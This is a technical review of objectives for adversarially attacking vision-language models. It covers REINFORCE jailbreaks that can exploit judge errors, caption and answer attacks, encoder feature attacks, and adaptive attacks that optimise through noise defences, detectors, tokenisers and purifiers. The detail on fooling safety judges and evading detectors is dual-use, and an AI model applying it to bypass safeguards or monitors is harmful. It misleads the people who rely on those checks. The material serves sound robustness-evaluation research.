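An attacker who optimises a judge's score may find responses that the judge wrongly calls harmful. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that text optimised to fool language-model judges can substantially inflate the scores they give. A REINFORCE attacker is not trying to fool the judge and can influence it only through the model's responses, but the search still keeps whatever scores well, even when the judge is wrong.

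The text PGD experiments give some idea of the size of the effect, because Geisler and colleagues used a judge based on Mistral 7B during the attack and one based on Llama 2 13B for the final score. The table compares the attack success rates measured with each judge, both for 128-token responses.

| Model | Target prefix: attack judge / final judge (%) | REINFORCE: attack judge / final judge (%) |
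|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66 / 58 | 96 / 70 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52 / 54 | 93 / 77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 19 | 26 / 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 / 55 | 60 / 48 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 84 / 80 | 97 / 90 |

On every model, the attack judge's score exceeds the final judge's by more under REINFORCE than under the target-prefix objective. On Gemma 1.1 2B, REINFORCE scores 30 points higher than the target-prefix objective with the attack judge but only 12 points higher with the final judge. On Llama 3, it scores seven points lower with the final judge. But with 512-token responses, REINFORCE scores higher with the final judge on all five models, as in the main results. The GCG experiments used the same judge for the attack and the final score, so they don't allow this comparison.

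Human labels also support this, though not conclusively. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls the combination of GCG and REINFORCE "explicit judge hacking" and includes it among the attacks whose responses people labelled. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the automatic judge JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for the REINFORCE version, slightly worse than guessing. Across several attacks, human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the optimisation went on.

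But the labels cover only flagged responses. If an attack turns many refusals into flagged responses while the share that is truly harmful stays constant, the attack is getting stronger, but these labels would not show it. A stronger finding from the same study is that when all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining judge also did much worse than usual. Scoring the final responses with a separate judge therefore removes only some of the false successes.

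Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's shortcomings affect their objective. They say that they saw no systematic problems in a random selection of successful attacks, and that the objective should improve as judges do. At least one of those examples is doubtful. Asked how to pirate files without getting caught, the model begins by recommending legal content and warning against copyrighted downloads. (The paper prints only the first six lines, so the model may have complied later.)

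### Images

Nobody appears to have published a test of this objective on images, where the attacker would sample a VLM's responses, score them, and backpropagate the REINFORCE gradient to the pixels. Geisler and colleagues and Xie and colleagues experimented only on text. *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (2025), also a text method, maximises a judge's estimate of the probability that the response is unsafe, and splits its objective into two differentiable parts.

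The closest work on VLMs is *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), which trains a separate attacker model. For each harmful request, the attacker model writes several attempts, each containing some text and a description that an image generator turns into a picture. The VLM responds to the text and picture together, and a judge scores each response from 1 to 5. Training favours attempts that scored above the average for that request, so the average acts much like the baseline in REINFORCE. But the gradient updates the attacker model's weights, not the image's pixels, so the results can't show how robust a VLM would be to the same objective under a perturbation budget.

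*Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* (2026) attacks VLMs through gradients on the image, without a fixed target text. Its objective is to raise entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, on the grounds that refusals depend on a few tokens where the model is already uncertain. No judge scores complete responses during the search. Other image attacks from 2026 still use a fixed target text, including *Attention Hijacking*, which optimises towards a predefined response, and the method of Cui and colleagues.

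The text results may not carry over to image attacks. Text PGD is the closer comparison because PGD on images also takes one gradient step at a time, with no set of candidates to choose from. Its 33-fold increase in computation per step may therefore be more realistic for images than GCG's ninefold increase. An image attack would at least avoid converting mixtures of tokens back into real ones.

Sign-based PGD would also move the pixels by full steps even when the weights are small, such as the −0.025 weights from four refusals. A few unrepresentative samples could therefore push the image as far as a reliable estimate would.

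An altered image could also mislead a judge that receives it as input. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) describes attacks that alter an image to get the highest possible score from a multimodal judge. If a judge that received the altered image guided the search, some changes could raise the score without making the VLM's response more harmful. The derivation above would also no longer hold, because it assumes that a response's score does not depend on the altered input. Geisler and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem in text by showing their judge the original request without the adversarial string. An evaluator could likewise show the judge the original image, or only the text of the request and the response.

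## Objectives for wrong captions and wrong answers

An attacker may want a vision-language model to be wrong rather than harmful. A false caption can mislead someone who cannot see the picture, and a wrong answer can mislead software that acts on the answer. These attacks mostly use the same likelihood objectives as attacks on refusals, but apply them to ordinary captions and answers, and they succeed if the output is no longer correct.

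An untargeted attacker raises the cross-entropy of a reference text, such as a human-written caption of the image, while a targeted attacker chooses a false text and lowers its cross-entropy.

### One reference among many correct captions

A photograph has many correct captions, and the untargeted objective makes only one of them less likely. The table compares two made-up altered images.

| | Image A | Image B |
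|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference caption | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Probability of other correct captions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of false captions | 0.099 | 0.8 |
| Loss on the reference caption | 6.91 | 2.30 |

An attacker who maximises the loss will keep image A, although the model still describes it correctly 90% of the time. Images like this are easy to find. If the reference begins with "A man", the search can make the word "A" very unlikely, and the model will write "The man" instead and get the rest of the caption right. The loss on that token can grow without limit, and because of teacher forcing, the later tokens do little to offset it.

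Li, Yang and colleagues say in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* that conventional untargeted attacks are often ineffective on these models because many different texts can be correct for the same image.

The targeted objective doesn't have this weakness. Caption probabilities add up to 1, so if a false caption reaches 0.9, the correct captions share at most 0.1. A low targeted loss therefore guarantees errors, but a high one doesn't guarantee correct captions, since the model may be writing some other false caption. Under the same threat model, the share of images on which an attacker can cause some error is at least as large as the share on which they can cause one particular error.

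### The ensemble in Robust CLIP

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) combined several attacks to test their own defence, FARE. CLIP is an image encoder that OpenAI trained together with a text encoder on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open VLM, use it. FARE retrains CLIP on adversarial images and then puts it back into the VLM. FARE² and FARE⁴ are the versions trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

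The researchers scored captions with CIDEr, which compares the words and short phrases in a caption with those in human captions and gives more weight to rare ones. LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP scores 115.5 on unaltered photographs from COCO, a dataset with five human captions per image. The researchers scored answers to questions with VQA accuracy, which gives credit for answers that human annotators also gave.

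The attack on captions runs in stages:

1. APGD runs for 100 steps in half precision against one human caption. The evaluator then computes the CIDEr score of the model's new caption and sets aside every COCO image that scores below 10.
2. The same attack runs against each of the other four human captions in turn, always on the images that remain.
3. For images that still score 10 or more, the evaluator takes the human caption whose attack did the most damage, starts from the image that this attack produced, and attacks again in single precision.

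For questions, the attack uses the five most frequent human answers, and an image drops out only when its score reaches zero. Two targeted attacks in single precision follow, towards the answers "Maybe" and "Word". (On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, the second was unnecessary.)

The half-precision runs handle the easy images quickly, which leaves time for the hard ones. The extra captions give the search new directions when the first one has led only to a paraphrase. Single precision recovers gradients lost to rounding. The targeted answers are wrong for almost any question, so an attack that reaches them can't end on a synonym of the right answer. The CIDEr check between stages also helps, because the evaluator chooses among the altered images by the success criterion rather than the loss, so image A in the example above would stay in the attack despite its high loss.

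Schlarmann and colleagues compared the ensemble with a single attack that Schlarmann and Hein published in 2023. They ran both attacks on OpenFlamingo, using 200 images from each dataset. One of the datasets, VQAv2, contains general questions about photographs.

| Encoder and budget | COCO, single attack (CIDEr) | COCO, ensemble (CIDEr) | VQAv2, single attack (%) | VQAv2, ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
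| CLIP, 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| CLIP, 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| FARE⁴, 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
| FARE⁴, 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

Both attacks ruin the captions on the undefended encoder, so results there don't reveal that the single attack is weak. On FARE⁴ at 4/255, the single attack leaves about three quarters of the 74.1 scored without an attack, whereas the ensemble leaves less than a third. Breaking an undefended model is therefore a poor check on whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence.

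The paper gives no scores after each stage, but neither higher precision nor more computation can easily explain the gap on captions. The single attack already ran in single precision, and it took 5 hours 8 minutes on average, against 40 minutes for the ensemble. The main remaining difference is that the ensemble used several human captions and relied on CIDEr to judge which attack had worked. On questions, the targeted answers may also have contributed.

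Each new caption also gives the attacker another try, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same number of captions for both. The cut-off slightly overstates the model's robustness, because an image that drops out with a score of 8 keeps that score, although further attack steps might have brought it to zero.

### Robust encoders in LLaVA, retested at 8/255

Malik, Naseer and Khan (June 2026) used the same kind of ensemble at twice the budget in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5 around different encoders and attacked each on 500 images per dataset. Their single attack was APGD in half precision against one human caption or answer.

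Sim-CLIP⁴ is a defence similar to FARE⁴. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-L were trained on adversarial images with captions from the web, a far larger collection than FARE's, and AdvXL-H was trained further on labelled photographs. The table averages results over two caption datasets and four question datasets.

| Encoder | Captions: clean / single / ensemble (CIDEr) | Questions: clean / single / ensemble (%) |
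|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 / 5.1 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 12.5 / 0.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 / 39.0 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 25.9 / 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 / 30.3 / 11.2 | 46.4 / 21.8 / 13.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 / 54.7 / 32.9 | 44.6 / 25.8 / 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 / 64.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 32.5 / 25.9 |

FARE⁴ and AdvXL-H appear equally robust on questions under the single attack, but AdvXL-H is seven points ahead under the ensemble. A weak attack can therefore hide the difference between two defences as well as exaggerate the robustness of each. On captions, switching from the single attack to the ensemble lowers FARE⁴'s remaining score by two thirds and AdvXLCLIP-L's by about a third.

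The single attack also makes undefended CLIP look partly robust. On VQAv2 at 8/255, accuracy is 26.3% under the single attack and zero under the ensemble. On TextVQA, accuracy under the single attack was 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so a competent search should do at least as well with the larger budget. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that something other than the budget stalled the search. Many of the answers are single words about which the model is nearly certain, and an untargeted attack in half precision easily loses its gradient on those.

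Malik and colleagues also trained the connector and language model around AdvXLCLIP-L on adversarial images. On questions, the extra training gained 1.5 points under the single attack and 4.3 under the ensemble. Here the weaker test understated the benefit of a defence. (They tested defences applied at run time too, such as noise added to the image.)

They attribute the low scores of FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ to the requirement that these encoders stay close to CLIP's original features. This may be right, but the encoders they compare also differ enormously in training data, so the table can't separate the two causes.

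### Making the model write a chosen sentence

FARE⁴ looked much stronger in the targeted tests of 2024. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six target texts, including a false warning about financial markets and an insult, and attacked 25 images for each with 10,000 steps of APGD. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact text appeared in the output. LLaVA with the original CLIP produced the target text in all 150 cases, even at 2/255. With FARE⁴, it never produced the text at 2/255 or 4/255, and the researchers call the model completely robust against these attacks.

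At 4/255, however, the untargeted ensemble cut the same model's COCO score from 102.4 to 40.9, so a model that never outputs the attacker's target sentence can still describe images badly under attack.

The targeted result also depended on the number of optimiser steps and on the target text. Success against the original CLIP at 2/255 fell from 100% with 10,000 steps to 59.3% with 500. At 500 steps, success ranged from 7 of 25 images to all 25 across the six texts. An evaluator who used only 500 steps and the hardest text would have measured 72% robustness for an undefended model.

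Malik and colleagues repeated the targeted test with three texts and 10,000 steps, using a FARE⁴ encoder they had retrained for larger images. The encoder partially resisted the attacks at 4/255, but most succeeded at 8/255. The versions of LLaVA built on AdvXLCLIP-L continued to resist. FARE⁴ was trained on changes of only up to 4/255, so its failure at twice that size is not surprising, but it means that "completely robust" cannot be taken to cover larger changes.

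Models appeared even more robust under a jailbreak objective. Schlarmann et al. ran the corpus attack from Qi et al., which optimizes images to make derogatory sentences likely, and tried 40 harmful requests with each resulting image.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary image | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| FARE⁴ | 13 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

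At eight times the training budget, the attack succeeded on only three more requests, but another objective had already cut the same model's caption score by more than half at 4/255. The two criteria measure different things, and a model may need less visual detail to keep refusing than to write a good caption. The corpus objective may also be too weak to expose the problem, and the researchers warn that this test might overestimate robustness.

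### Attacks on the encoder alone

An attacker can ignore captions and answers altogether and work on the encoder's features. If $g$ is the encoder, the untargeted version pushes the features away from their clean values, and the targeted version pulls them towards those of another picture $x'$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2^2, \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g(x')\|_2^2$$

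The untargeted search can't start from the original image. The gradient of the squared distance is $2J^\top(g(x+\delta) - g(x))$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels, and at $\delta = 0$ the difference in features is zero. The attacker therefore adds a little noise first.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) recommend this approach because it takes little computation. The gradient passes only through the encoder, which contains between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four VLMs they attacked. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, it contains 0.9%. These shares indicate the time saved only roughly, because computation also depends on how many patches and tokens each part processes. The attack also needs no human captions.

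The attacks ran for 50 steps per image on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired at random with another photograph as the target. A small language model then compared the VLM's descriptions. The untargeted attack succeeded if the new description differed in meaning from the original, and the targeted attack succeeded if it matched the target picture. The budgets are large, since ε = 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255.

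| Model | Encoder's share of parameters (%) | Untargeted ASR, ε = 0.05 (%) | Targeted ASR, ε = 0.05 (%) | Targeted ASR, ε = 0.20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 18 | 93.7 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 14 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM 7B | 1.6 | 99.8 | 26.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10 | 93.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Phi-3.5-Vision resists 98% of the targeted attacks but only 7% of the untargeted ones. Zini and colleagues describe it as highly robust in the targeted setting, but targeted attacks did not succeed more often when the budget grew fourfold. A larger budget can only help a good search, so the limit was probably the 50 steps or the objective, which requires the attacker to reproduce all the features of an unrelated picture at once.

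Part of the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks may come from the judge. If it labels paraphrases as different in meaning, it will count some failed untargeted attacks as successes and some successful targeted attacks as failures.

No one has run this attack and an end-to-end attack on the same models under the same conditions, so it is unclear which is stronger. Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA output exact sentences with a budget of 2/255. That goal is much harder and the budget much smaller than any in the table, but they used 200 times as many steps.

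The encoder-only objective is likely to be weaker under a tight budget because it gives every feature change equal weight, while the rest of the model is more sensitive to some changes than to others. Suppose the connector multiplies one feature by 0.1 and another by 1. An image that moves the first feature by 10 changes the connector's output by 1, while an image that moves the second by 3 changes the output by 3. The encoder-only attacker prefers the first image, but an attacker who uses gradients from the whole model can find the second.

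Li and colleagues make a similar objection to existing black-box attacks, which use features from a substitute encoder and leave out the connector. In their example, such an attack on a picture of a bird eating an apple only made the model write "food" instead of "apple". Their basic objective lowers the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of a reference caption. This brings language into the loss, though again through a single caption. They also add a substitute for the connector.

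### When the defence and the test use the same distance

FARE trains the encoder against almost exactly the untargeted attack on features. If $g_0$ is the original CLIP and $g$ the encoder in training, the loss for an image is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(g, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD approximates the maximum distance in ten steps, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce it. Measuring robustness by the same distance then tests the encoder on the quantity it was trained to reduce.

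Schlarmann and colleagues report both this distance and the scores under end-to-end attack, so readers can see how far the two agree. They also tested TeCoA, an older defence that trains CLIP to classify adversarial images correctly without trying to preserve the original features. In the table, "rise" is the second column minus the first, and the LLaVA score is the average over two caption datasets and two question datasets.

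| Encoder | Squared distance from original CLIP, clean image | Same, under attack at 4/255 | Rise | LLaVA score under the ensemble at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 | 903.8 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 | 65.0 | 19.0 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 | 71.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 | 42.3 | 24.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 | 34.3 | 26.3 |

The distance overstates FARE's advantage over TeCoA. Under attack, the features of FARE² are three times closer to the original than those of TeCoA⁴, yet LLaVA does worse with FARE². FARE⁴ does four times better than TeCoA⁴ on distance, but its LLaVA score is only 2.3 points higher. Most of TeCoA's distance exists before any attack, because its training moved the features.

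The rise in squared distance agrees much better with the LLaVA scores, with only the two weakest defences in the wrong order. (The comparison is rough, because a difference between squared distances isn't a distance.) A fairer feature test would therefore measure how far an attack moves each encoder's features from their own clean values.

Even this could miss an attack on FARE. To save memory, FARE's training uses only the class token, a single vector that summarises the picture, whereas LLaVA uses the individual patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. Distances between patch vectors would be a more independent test, but Zini and colleagues attacked only ordinary encoders.

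Small changes in the features can also cause large drops in caption quality. In the version of LLaVA that Malik and colleagues trained on adversarial images, the visual features of attacked and clean images have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the ensemble at 8/255 cuts that model's average caption score from 92.1 to 43.5. If both figures come from the same kind of attack, an evaluator who looked only at the features would have missed the loss of more than half the caption score.

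### Raising uncertainty at a few words

Another untargeted objective needs no reference caption. It raises the entropy of the model's predictions, which at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} p_t(w) \log p_t(w)$$

and the attacker maximises the sum of $H_t$ over a set of positions in the caption that the model wrote for the clean image.

He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Few Tokens Matter*, varied which caption positions the attack objective included. They ranked the words of each clean caption by entropy and attacked the highest-entropy share, from 20% to 100%. They used PGD at 8/255 on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL3.5 4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. On all three models, attacking the top 20% lowered CIDEr most, attacking every position lowered it less, and attacking intermediate shares lowered it least.

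Their explanation is that captions have a few points where the model could go several ways, and that the rest follows almost automatically. The gradient suggests a further reason. The slope of the entropy with respect to the logit of word $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H_t)$$

With just two possible words, the size of this slope is 0.007 when the likelier word has a probability of 0.999, 0.20 at 0.9, and 0.10 at 0.6. Words that are almost certain barely affect the search, but fairly settled words can pull on the pixels harder than truly open choices do. All positions share one perturbation, so including the fairly settled words may use up changes that would have done more at the open ones. (This doesn't explain why attacking every position works better than attacking half of them.)

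The drops in CIDEr all lie between about 0.66 and 0.80 in the paper's units, so attacking all positions still achieves more than four fifths of the best result. The comparison shows that attacking a fifth of the positions is enough for the full effect, but it doesn't show that the other positions are harmless, since an attack on one word also changes the words that follow.

Another test also shows that false words already in the context help to keep a caption wrong. He and colleagues kept the text that the model had written for an attacked image and replaced the image with the original. Harmful continuations became rarer but remained more common than in captions of clean images.

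Entropy is still only a proxy for error. If the probabilities of the two most likely words move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.51 and 0.49, the entropy rises to nearly the maximum for two words, but a model that always picks the most likely word still produces the same caption. And if the two words are synonyms, the caption is correct with either one.

Only about 2% of the captions generated under attack were both correct and safe. A GPT-4o judge labelled 34.9% of them harmful on Qwen, 41.3% on InternVL and 49.4% on LLaVA, although the objective does not target harm. These rates are not comparable with jailbreak success rates, because a caption counts as harmful if it falsely mentions violence, such as describing a child choking when the photograph shows a child with a spoon.

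### Models that give scores

Some VLMs judge pictures instead of describing them. Developers use them to rate how well a generated image matches its prompt, or whether an image is safe to publish. An attacker wants a high score, which is neither a particular text nor simply a wrong one. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* distinguishes three ways of getting a score from such a model:

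- The judge answers one yes-or-no question $q$ about the image, and the score is the probability of "Yes", $s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, q)$.
- The judge answers several smaller questions, and a formula combines the results into one score.
- The judge writes a rating, with or without reasons, and a program reads the number from the text.

For a single yes-or-no question, a target text of "Yes" works well because making "Yes" more likely is the same as raising the score. With several questions, the attacker has to change many answers at once. If the score is the average of five answers, for example, forcing one to "Yes" raises it by at most a fifth of the scale.

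A target-text objective suits written ratings worst, because the likelihood of an exact text gives no credit for a near miss. If an attacker targets the rating 10 and compares two altered images, one that makes the model answer 9 and one that makes it answer 2, the objective gives the first no extra credit for being closer.

| | Image C | Image D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a rating of 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
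| Otherwise the judge writes | 2 | 9 |
| Loss on the target "10" | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| Average rating | 3.6 | 9.05 |

The attacker who minimises the loss keeps C, with an average rating of 3.6, and discards D, which would almost always receive a 9.

The attacker also can't change the judge's instructions and may not know which kind of scoring it uses. Attacks that the researchers adapted from ordinary VLMs raised scores under all three schemes, but often by a limited amount. The paper attributes this partly to the mismatch between objective and scoring method. Its own attack makes "Yes" a likely answer to simple questions about the image, on the theory that most ratings depend on such checks. It also moves the model's internal representations closer to those of images with high scores. An evaluator measuring a judge's robustness should therefore report how much its score changed, because counting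 only exact matches to the target text would record image D as a failed attack.

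## Including the defence in the objective

A defence is often an extra step around the model, such as adding noise to the image or rejecting suspicious inputs. If an evaluator optimises an image against the undefended model and then tests it on the defended one, the loss omits the extra step, so a low ASR may only show that the attack used the wrong objective.

Suppose a developer flips every picture left to right before the model processes it. Adversarial images optimised without the flip may well fail, and the ASR might drop from 90% to 10%. But an attacker who knows about the flip can optimise the mirrored picture instead and flip the result back before sending it. This attack stays within the same perturbation budget and works about as well as the original did on the undefended model, so the 10% figure makes a nearly useless defence look very effective.

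If $D$ is the defence, the two attackers solve different problems:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(F(D(x+\delta)),\, y_{\text{target}})$$

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The most direct way to build one is to include the defence $D$ in the loss, but this is harder when $D$ is random, rejects some inputs or has no usable gradient.

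### Random changes to the image

If the defence adds fresh noise to each picture, even a fully informed attacker can't know the next draw. The attacker can still look for an image that works on average. Athalye and colleagues published this method in 2018 as expectation over transformation (EOT). For transformations $T$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, the objective and its estimate from $K$ draws are

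$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[L(F(T(x+\delta)),\, y_{\text{target}})\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(F(T_k(x+\delta)),\, y_{\text{target}})$$

At each step, the attacker draws $K$ new transformations and averages the gradients. If the gradients for one pixel value are 5, −4 and 2 on three noisy copies, the average is 1, so the attacker lowers the value. Using the second copy alone, PGD would have raised it by a full step. Averaging takes about $K$ times as much computation per step as using a single copy.

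The defence in *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a VLM on a picture and nine noisy copies of it. A small language model converts the ten responses into vectors, an algorithm groups the vectors into two clusters, and the system returns the response closest to the centre of the larger cluster.

To test the defence, the researchers trained a single adversarial image in advance for each VLM and paired it with harmful requests from a public benchmark. The defence lowered the average ASR from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 7B, and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where the attack rarely succeeded even without the defence. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, the ASR fell from 58.8% without the defence to 25.8% at the most effective noise level, which was three times the default.

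Su and colleagues report no attack optimised through the noise and the clustering. Because of the vote, such an attack could perform very differently from one that ignores the defence. Suppose that the clusters separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and that each of the ten copies independently leads to harm with the same probability. If that probability is 30%, at least six of the ten responses are harmful in only 5% of cases. If it is 70%, at least six are harmful in 85% of cases. The vote therefore lowers the success rate of the weaker attack and raises that of the stronger one. An attacker who averages the loss over noisy copies is trying to raise this per-copy probability.

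For image classifiers, a related technique, randomised smoothing, can come with a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a budget. Su and colleagues use the name but offer no such guarantee. Their results support only the narrower claim that the defence blocks many attempts that use an image made for the undefended model.

Malik and colleagues added random noise to pictures for LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary CLIP encoder. They consider an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the operator does to the picture at run time. They call this setting black-box, although the attacker lacks only knowledge of the defence. They also built expectation over transformation (EOT) into their ensemble attack, with a noise range that covered the one in use. Even against this attack, the noise raised caption and question scores from near zero to levels comparable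 with those of robust models, and it lowered scores on clean pictures only slightly.

They explain this by saying that an adversarial image puts the encoder's features in an unstable position. As they added more noise, the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. This shows why noise disrupts the adversarial images they measured, but another image within the budget might still keep its features in a damaging position under noise. EOT is designed to find such an image.

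Malik and colleagues say that the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries". An attack that averages over noise can fail because it uses too few noisy copies or too few steps. Increasing both and trying several starting points would show whether the gain depends on a limited search. The existing adaptive test of this defence supports the claim that the noise helps against one attack that takes it into account.

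### Detectors

A detector gives each input a score $s$ and rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The attacker now needs an image that causes the behaviour and also gets past the detector:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to } s(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

PGD can't project onto the second condition as easily as it does onto the perturbation budget, so attackers usually turn it into a penalty:

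$$L(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda \max(0,\; s(x+\delta) - \tau)$$

The penalty is zero for any image the detector accepts, so the attacker gains nothing by making the image look even more ordinary. If $\lambda$ is too small, the search ends on images that the detector rejects. If it is too large, the search ends on images that the detector accepts but that fail to achieve the attack's goal. The attacker therefore tries several values of $\lambda$.

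The success criterion has to change too, because an attack succeeds only if the detector accepts the input and the judge finds the response harmful. Suppose 70% of the images made against the model without the detector produce harmful responses, and the detector rejects 90% of those images. The ASR is then 7%, but none of the images was made to pass the detector.

Rando and colleagues examined whether an existing filter would catch their attacks on Chameleon. The filter rejects prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence of tokens is under the model. GCG's gibberish strings raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51. The adversarial images lowered it by 1.14 or 1.21 compared with ordinary pictures, depending on the variant. The images would therefore pass the filter, although the attacker had done nothing to evade it.

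GCG's effect on perplexity also varies with the number of requests used to optimise the string. When the researchers optimised one string on ten requests at once, perplexity rose by 0.14, compared with 3.02 for 20 requests. A perplexity threshold that catches some of these strings would miss others, even when the search includes no penalty for perplexity.

They did not test detectors that examine the pixels directly, because earlier work on image classifiers had found that attackers can easily bypass defences based on image statistics.

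### Steps without a usable gradient

Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that blocks the gradient. Suppose a system rounds an input to the nearest whole number $u$, and the attacker wants to minimise $(u-3)^2$. If the input is 1.2, then $u = 1$, and a slight change to the input leaves $u$ at 1. The gradient is zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose how to change the input.

The solution is to run the real step forwards but pretend on the way back that it was something smoother. If the attacker treats rounding as if it left the number unchanged, the slope becomes $2(1-3) = -4$, which correctly indicates that the input should increase. In general, if $q$ is the real step and $h$ a differentiable approximation of it, the attacker uses

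$$\nabla_x L(F(q(x)),\, y_{\text{target}}) \approx \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u L(F(u),\, y_{\text{target}})\Big|_{u = q(x)}$$

Chameleon has a step like this even without a defence. Its image tokeniser turns a picture into 1,024 vectors and replaces each with one token from a fixed set. A small change to the pixels usually leaves all the tokens unchanged.

Rando and colleagues trained a two-layer network to imitate the replacement step. In the embedding variant, the network produces the language model's input vectors. In the one-hot variant, it produces a probability for each of 16,384 tokens, and the language model receives a mixture of the corresponding vectors. The one-hot network gave one token nearly all the probability, so the gradient vanished for every other token, much as it does for a classifier with oversized logits. Raising the temperature of its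 softmax to 6 made the attack work.

They optimised the images with the approximation in place in both directions, and then tested the finished images on the real tokeniser.

| Variant | ASR through the approximation (%) | ASR through the real tokeniser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| One-hot | 71.3 | 47.5 |

Out of 80 requests, successes fell from 56 to none with the embedding network and from 57 to 38 with the one-hot network. This is probably because the embedding network can produce vectors that match no real token, and the attack came to depend on them. The one-hot network can only mix the vectors of real tokens, so its output stays closer to something the tokeniser could produce.

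These results could lead an evaluator to underestimate or overestimate Chameleon's robustness. The 70.0% was measured on a model with a replacement part, and the same images don't achieve it on Chameleon itself. But an evaluator who tried only the embedding variant on the real tokeniser would measure an ASR of zero and might conclude that the tokeniser protects the model. The one-hot variant shows that it doesn't. Even 47.5% is a lower bound, because the search never used the real path to measure its progress. An attack that ran the real tokeniser in the forward pass, or at least used it to choose which image to keep, might succeed more often.

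Purifiers present a similar problem. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, on pairs of adversarial and clean images. This model reconstructs each picture before the VLM receives it, and a second model writes protective text to precede the user's question. The researchers report that the defence also resists attacks missing from its training data.

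An unseen attack can still be a fixed one that isn't adapted to the defence. In the paper's formulas, the attacker's loss depends only on the VLM, not on the purifier or the protective text. One of the paper's checks takes 121 images from an existing attack and compares their features before and after purification. These tests support the claim that the purifier removes patterns from attacks that ignore it, including some new ones. The threat model doesn't include an attacker who optimises through the purifier, so the reported transfer to unseen attacks can't replace an adaptive test.

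Zhu, Hua and colleagues make a related criticism of older filters such as JPEG compression, calling them "often less effective against adaptive attacks". A first adaptive attack on their own diffusion purifier would be simple to set up. The purifier should return nearly the same picture, so the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as having no effect when computing the gradient, averaging over several runs because diffusion is random.

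### Defences inside the model

Adversarial training changes the model's weights and adds no step at run time, so running PGD on the trained model automatically includes the defence in the loss. Reusing adversarial images made for the original model leaves the defence out, though the two tests may look the same in a table of results.

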